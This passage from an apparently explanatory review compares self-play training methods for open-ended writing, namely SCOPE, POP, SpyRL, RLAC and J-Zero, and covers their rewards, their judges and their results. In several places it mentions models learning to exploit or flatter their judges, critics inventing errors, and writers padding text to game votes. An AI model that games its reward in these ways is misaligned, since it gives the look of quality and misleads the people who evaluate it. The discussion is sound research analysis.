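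Qwen2.5-7B gained the most, rising 10.4 points from 24.4 to 34.8. Training the same model on about 9,000 tasks from outside sources brought it to 33.4. But 6.5 of the 10.4 points came in the first round, when the model was also learning the format for using the search tool. GPT-5.4-mini graded all these answers, with no human raters. The results therefore don't show whether people would find the essays and plans better, or whether the solver learned to write what language models reward.

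The challenger needed to keep learning. When Kwan and colleagues froze it after the first round, the solver gained only 0.8 points over the next two rounds instead of 3.4, because the tasks became too easy. The quality of the criteria mattered more than the skill of the grader. Replacing the grader with a model of 4 or 32 billion parameters hardly changed the results. Letting the 4-billion-parameter model write the criteria lowered the score by 2.8 points, because its criteria often left out specific facts, so almost any answer on the topic could pass.

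*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler variant called POP. One model reads a text, writes a task and a reference answer, then writes up to 32 answers without seeing the text. With the text available again, it writes the criteria and grades the answers. Training then favours the best-scoring answer to each task over the worst. It excludes pairs whose lengths differ by more than 100 words, so that the model doesn't just learn to write longer answers.

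POP does not train the model to set better tasks, so it is self-play only in a loose sense. The gains were about 1 to 5 points. An already fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B improved from 59.8 to 62.6 on creative writing and from 40.4 to 41.1 on health questions. GPT-4.1-mini graded both, so the evidence for POP has the same gap as the evidence for SCOPE.

On fixed examples, written criteria make judges harder to fool. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge. All nine did better with criteria, and DeepSeek-V3.2's average accuracy rose from 36% to 75%. But when Liu and colleagues gave criteria to a judge during training, the model being trained still learned to exploit that judge. A judge that resists known tricks may therefore still be fooled by new ones that a model finds during training.

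### Finding the writer who saw less

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, replaced the question of how good a text is with a question that has a known answer. Their method, SpyRL, borrows from a party game in which one player secretly has different information and the others try to work out who it is. A round with summaries has five steps:

1. A program picks one of five players, all copies of the same model, as the spy. Four players receive a complete government report, and the spy receives one with a continuous fifth of the text blanked out.
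2. All five write a summary.
3. Each player reads the five summaries and votes for the one that it thinks the spy wrote. A player who is unsure can abstain.
4. A voter earns 1 point for naming the spy and 0 otherwise. The program chose the spy, so it can score this exactly.
5. Writers lose reward when they attract votes.

Let *m*ₛ be the number of votes for the spy, *m*ⱼ the number for another player *j*, and *m̄* the average for the four players who are not the spy. The writers' rewards are

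spy: −*β*(*m*ₛ − *m̄*)

player *j*: *β*(*m*ₛ − *m̄*)/4 − *λ*(*m*ⱼ − *m̄*)

The numbers *β* and *λ* set the strength of each part. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes, and two other players get one each, so that *m̄* is 0.5. The spy receives −2.5. The two players with one vote receive 0.125 each and the two with no votes receive 1.125 each, so the rewards add up to zero.

The spy has to hide the gap in its knowledge, while the others have to show that they have none. Because the spy's position is harder, training compares each reward with the usual reward for that role. It also alternates between improving the writers and improving the voters. When Wang and colleagues trained both at once on mathematics, average accuracy on five tests fell from 42.4% to 35.3%, while alternating raised it to 50.8%. They suggest that early votes are too unreliable for the writers to learn from, and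 that the voters then learn little from the poor writing.

GPT-4o compared answers from Qwen3-8B before and after training, judging each pair in both orders. The trained model won 75.4% of comparisons on average across five collections of summaries and 77.3% across two collections of creative-writing tasks.

It is less clear whether votes are a good measure of writing. In 100 games for each task, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank the five texts, and those with more votes tended to rank lower. But while the voters' reward is based on an exact answer, the writers' reward depends on the votes, which are still judgments by a language model. Votes on stories also track quality partly because the instructions list shallow content, weak narrative craft and low creativity as grounds for suspicion.

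The game keeps this taste in check, since voters lose reward when they rely on signs that don't reveal the spy. It selects for evidence that the writer saw the whole source. For a summary, that is close to completeness, which is part of quality. But a story isn't necessarily better because its writer read the full prompt. Writers might also learn to scatter details from the source through their text just to prove they saw it.

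Wang and colleagues also describe the spy's handicap in two ways. In their main account of the story game, the spy sees the prompt with 20% of it removed, but the instructions they print tell players that the spy saw no prompt. If the spy saw no prompt, voters could often find the spy by checking whether a story fits the theme.

Human judgments support SpyRL better than they support the methods that use written criteria. Ten doctoral students ranked anonymous responses to 400 creative-writing tasks, and preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model to its untrained version 80% of the time on one collection of tasks and 85% on the other. The gains were larger for novelty and emotion than for coherence and consistency, so the game seems to have done more than make the writing safe and complete. However, only one person ranked the responses to each task, and people did not judge the summaries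 or the 8-billion-parameter model.

Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o agreed well with the students. When GPT-4o preferred SpyRL's text overall, the student did too 91% of the time. But the students preferred SpyRL's texts in nearly 80% of all comparisons, so a judge that always chose SpyRL would have come fairly close to 91%.

SpyRL and training with GPT-4o as a direct grader produced writing of about the same quality, with SpyRL winning 48.9% and 48.2% of the comparisons. The grader cost about $900. The game's main advantage is therefore that it doesn't need a stronger model.

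### A critic that has to name a fault

In mathematics, DeepMind's Bob could earn reward by inventing errors that the judge believed. *RLAC* (2025) removes that option by requiring the critic to name one fault, which an outside tool checks. For example, a *generator* writes a short biography, the critic picks the claim most likely to be wrong, and the tool looks it up in Wikipedia. The critic gets 1 and the generator 0 if the claim is wrong, and the rewards are reversed if it is right. Both players start as copies of one model, and training continually updates both.

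Checking one fault can stand in for checking everything. Let *R*(*c*) be 1 if a text meets criterion *c* and 0 if it doesn't. A text is fully correct only if it meets every criterion, which is the same as

min over *c* of *R*(*c*) = 1

If the critic always found a criterion with *R*(*c*) = 0 when one existed, nobody would need to check the others. In practice, the critic misses faults, and it improves only as it learns during training where the generator tends to go wrong.

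When Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, the share of stated facts that were correct rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 438,949 checks, compared with 76,800 for the critic. On programming tasks, where the critic proposes a test that the program might fail, the average score of an already fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model rose from 55.1 to 56.6.

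Two variations with a 4-billion-parameter model show what the method depends on:

| Eight-sentence biographies | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Tool gives random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic that keeps learning | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The contest achieved nothing when the verdicts were random, so competition cannot replace a reliable check. Training against a frozen critic gave the generator a slightly higher share of correct facts than training against a learning critic, but the generator stated fewer facts, including fewer correct ones. It also learned to avoid the errors that the frozen critic looked for. After 16 rounds, about 81% of the facts that the frozen critic picked were correct, compared with about 60% for the learning critic.

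Programming showed a similar pattern. Over three rounds, the share of tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% for the frozen critic but stayed above 39% for the learning critic. The generator's final accuracy on one benchmark was 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the learning one. This supports DeepMind's finding that the critic should train alongside the solver, although the difference in final accuracy is small.

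The paper presents RLAC as a method for open-ended writing and suggests stories and scientific text as further uses. Its tests cover only biographies and programs, where a tool can check each point. The same fact-checking tool supplied both the reward and the biographies' final scores, and no people rated the biographies. These scores don't show whether the biographies are well organised or include the facts that matter most. A critic could object that an essay's argument is dull, but no tool could confirm that, and a critic rewarded only for confirmed faults would stop making such objections.

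### Training the judge as well

A model trained with a fixed judge can learn only the distinctions that the judge already makes. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue in *J-Zero* that this limits earlier methods such as Language Self-Play (Kuba and colleagues, 2025), in which a model generates its own tasks and a fixed judge scores the answers. J-Zero trains the judge as well.

Its challenger earns more reward when the solver scores lower, and is penalized for repeating itself. The solver then trains on the tasks where its scores vary most, because it can learn most clearly from them which answers work better. After both have trained, the judge trains on pairs of answers.

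If the judge's own scores decided which answer in a pair was better, training would reinforce the judge's biases. Chu and colleagues instead infer the order from how the answers came about:

- The solver's answer ranks above the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer.
- An answer built up from smaller parts ranks above one that the solver wrote in a single attempt. The challenger divides the task, the solver deals with each part, and the challenger combines the results.

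Let *J* be the judge's score for an answer. Training adjusts the judge to reduce

−log(1/(1 + e^(−(*J*(better) − *J*(worse)))))

This loss is 0.31 if the judge scores the supposedly better answer 2 and the other 1, and 1.31 if the scores are swapped, so training changes the judge much more when it ranks the answers in the wrong order.

These pairs should keep the judge from drifting, but their order is assumed and can be wrong in individual cases. An answer assembled from parts may be repetitive or disjointed. It may also tend to be longer, and the judge could learn to reward length instead of quality. The paper describes the method as working from "zero data", but the judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model.

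J-Zero scored an average of 8.0 points higher than the comparison methods on three open-ended benchmarks. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the other methods got worse after two. Chu and colleagues attribute this mainly to training the judge, because a frozen judge gave weaker results. But SCOPE was still making small gains after six rounds with a frozen judge, so a fixed judge doesn't always stop improvement early, at least when the judge can consult a source that the solver can't see. Open-ended benchmarks also need a judge, so a higher score could reflect better answers or biases that the two judges share.

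### Checks from outside

Researchers can detect some failures by testing the model on a related task that has an answer key. A model that has learned only to flatter its judge should not get better at answering questions with fixed answers, following rules that a program can check, or writing summaries that resemble ones written by someone else.

| System | Outside standard | Result | What it doesn't measure |
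|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | Short questions with known answers | Up 7.8 to 13.8 points | Quality of long answers |
| POP | Explicit instructions, such as a word limit | Up 2.0 and 4.9 points | Whether the text is worth reading |
| SpyRL (8B) | Overlap in wording with reference summaries of government reports | Up from 29.0 to 34.1 | Accuracy and clarity |
| J-Zero | Eleven tests with checkable answers | 4.2 points above the alternative method | Quality of open-ended answers |

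These results make it unlikely that the systems learned only tricks, but a model could still have improved at facts and reasoning while its essays became more ingratiating. SpyRL's results show that such skills are only loosely connected. After training on mathematics, the 4-billion-parameter model solved more problems, but its creative writing won only 40.9% of comparisons with the untrained version's.

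Blind ratings by people test open-ended quality more directly, but people can be swayed by rhetoric, and a reader who doesn't know the subject can't tell whether a research plan would work. Judging such a plan would require experts, more time for the raters, or the outcome of the research itself.

Most of this work aims to improve capability rather than oversight. Kwan and colleagues want models to improve without human-written tasks or stronger models as judges, and Huang and colleagues want to reduce the cost of training data. Their judges don't have to supervise a much stronger system, since SCOPE's judge is the model the solver started from and SpyRL's voters start out as capable as its writers. None of these experiments tested whether a person could use the criteria, the votes or the critic to find a serious mistake in work beyond their own ability. RLAC comes closest, because its critic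 reduces a whole biography to one claim, which a person with an encyclopedia could check.
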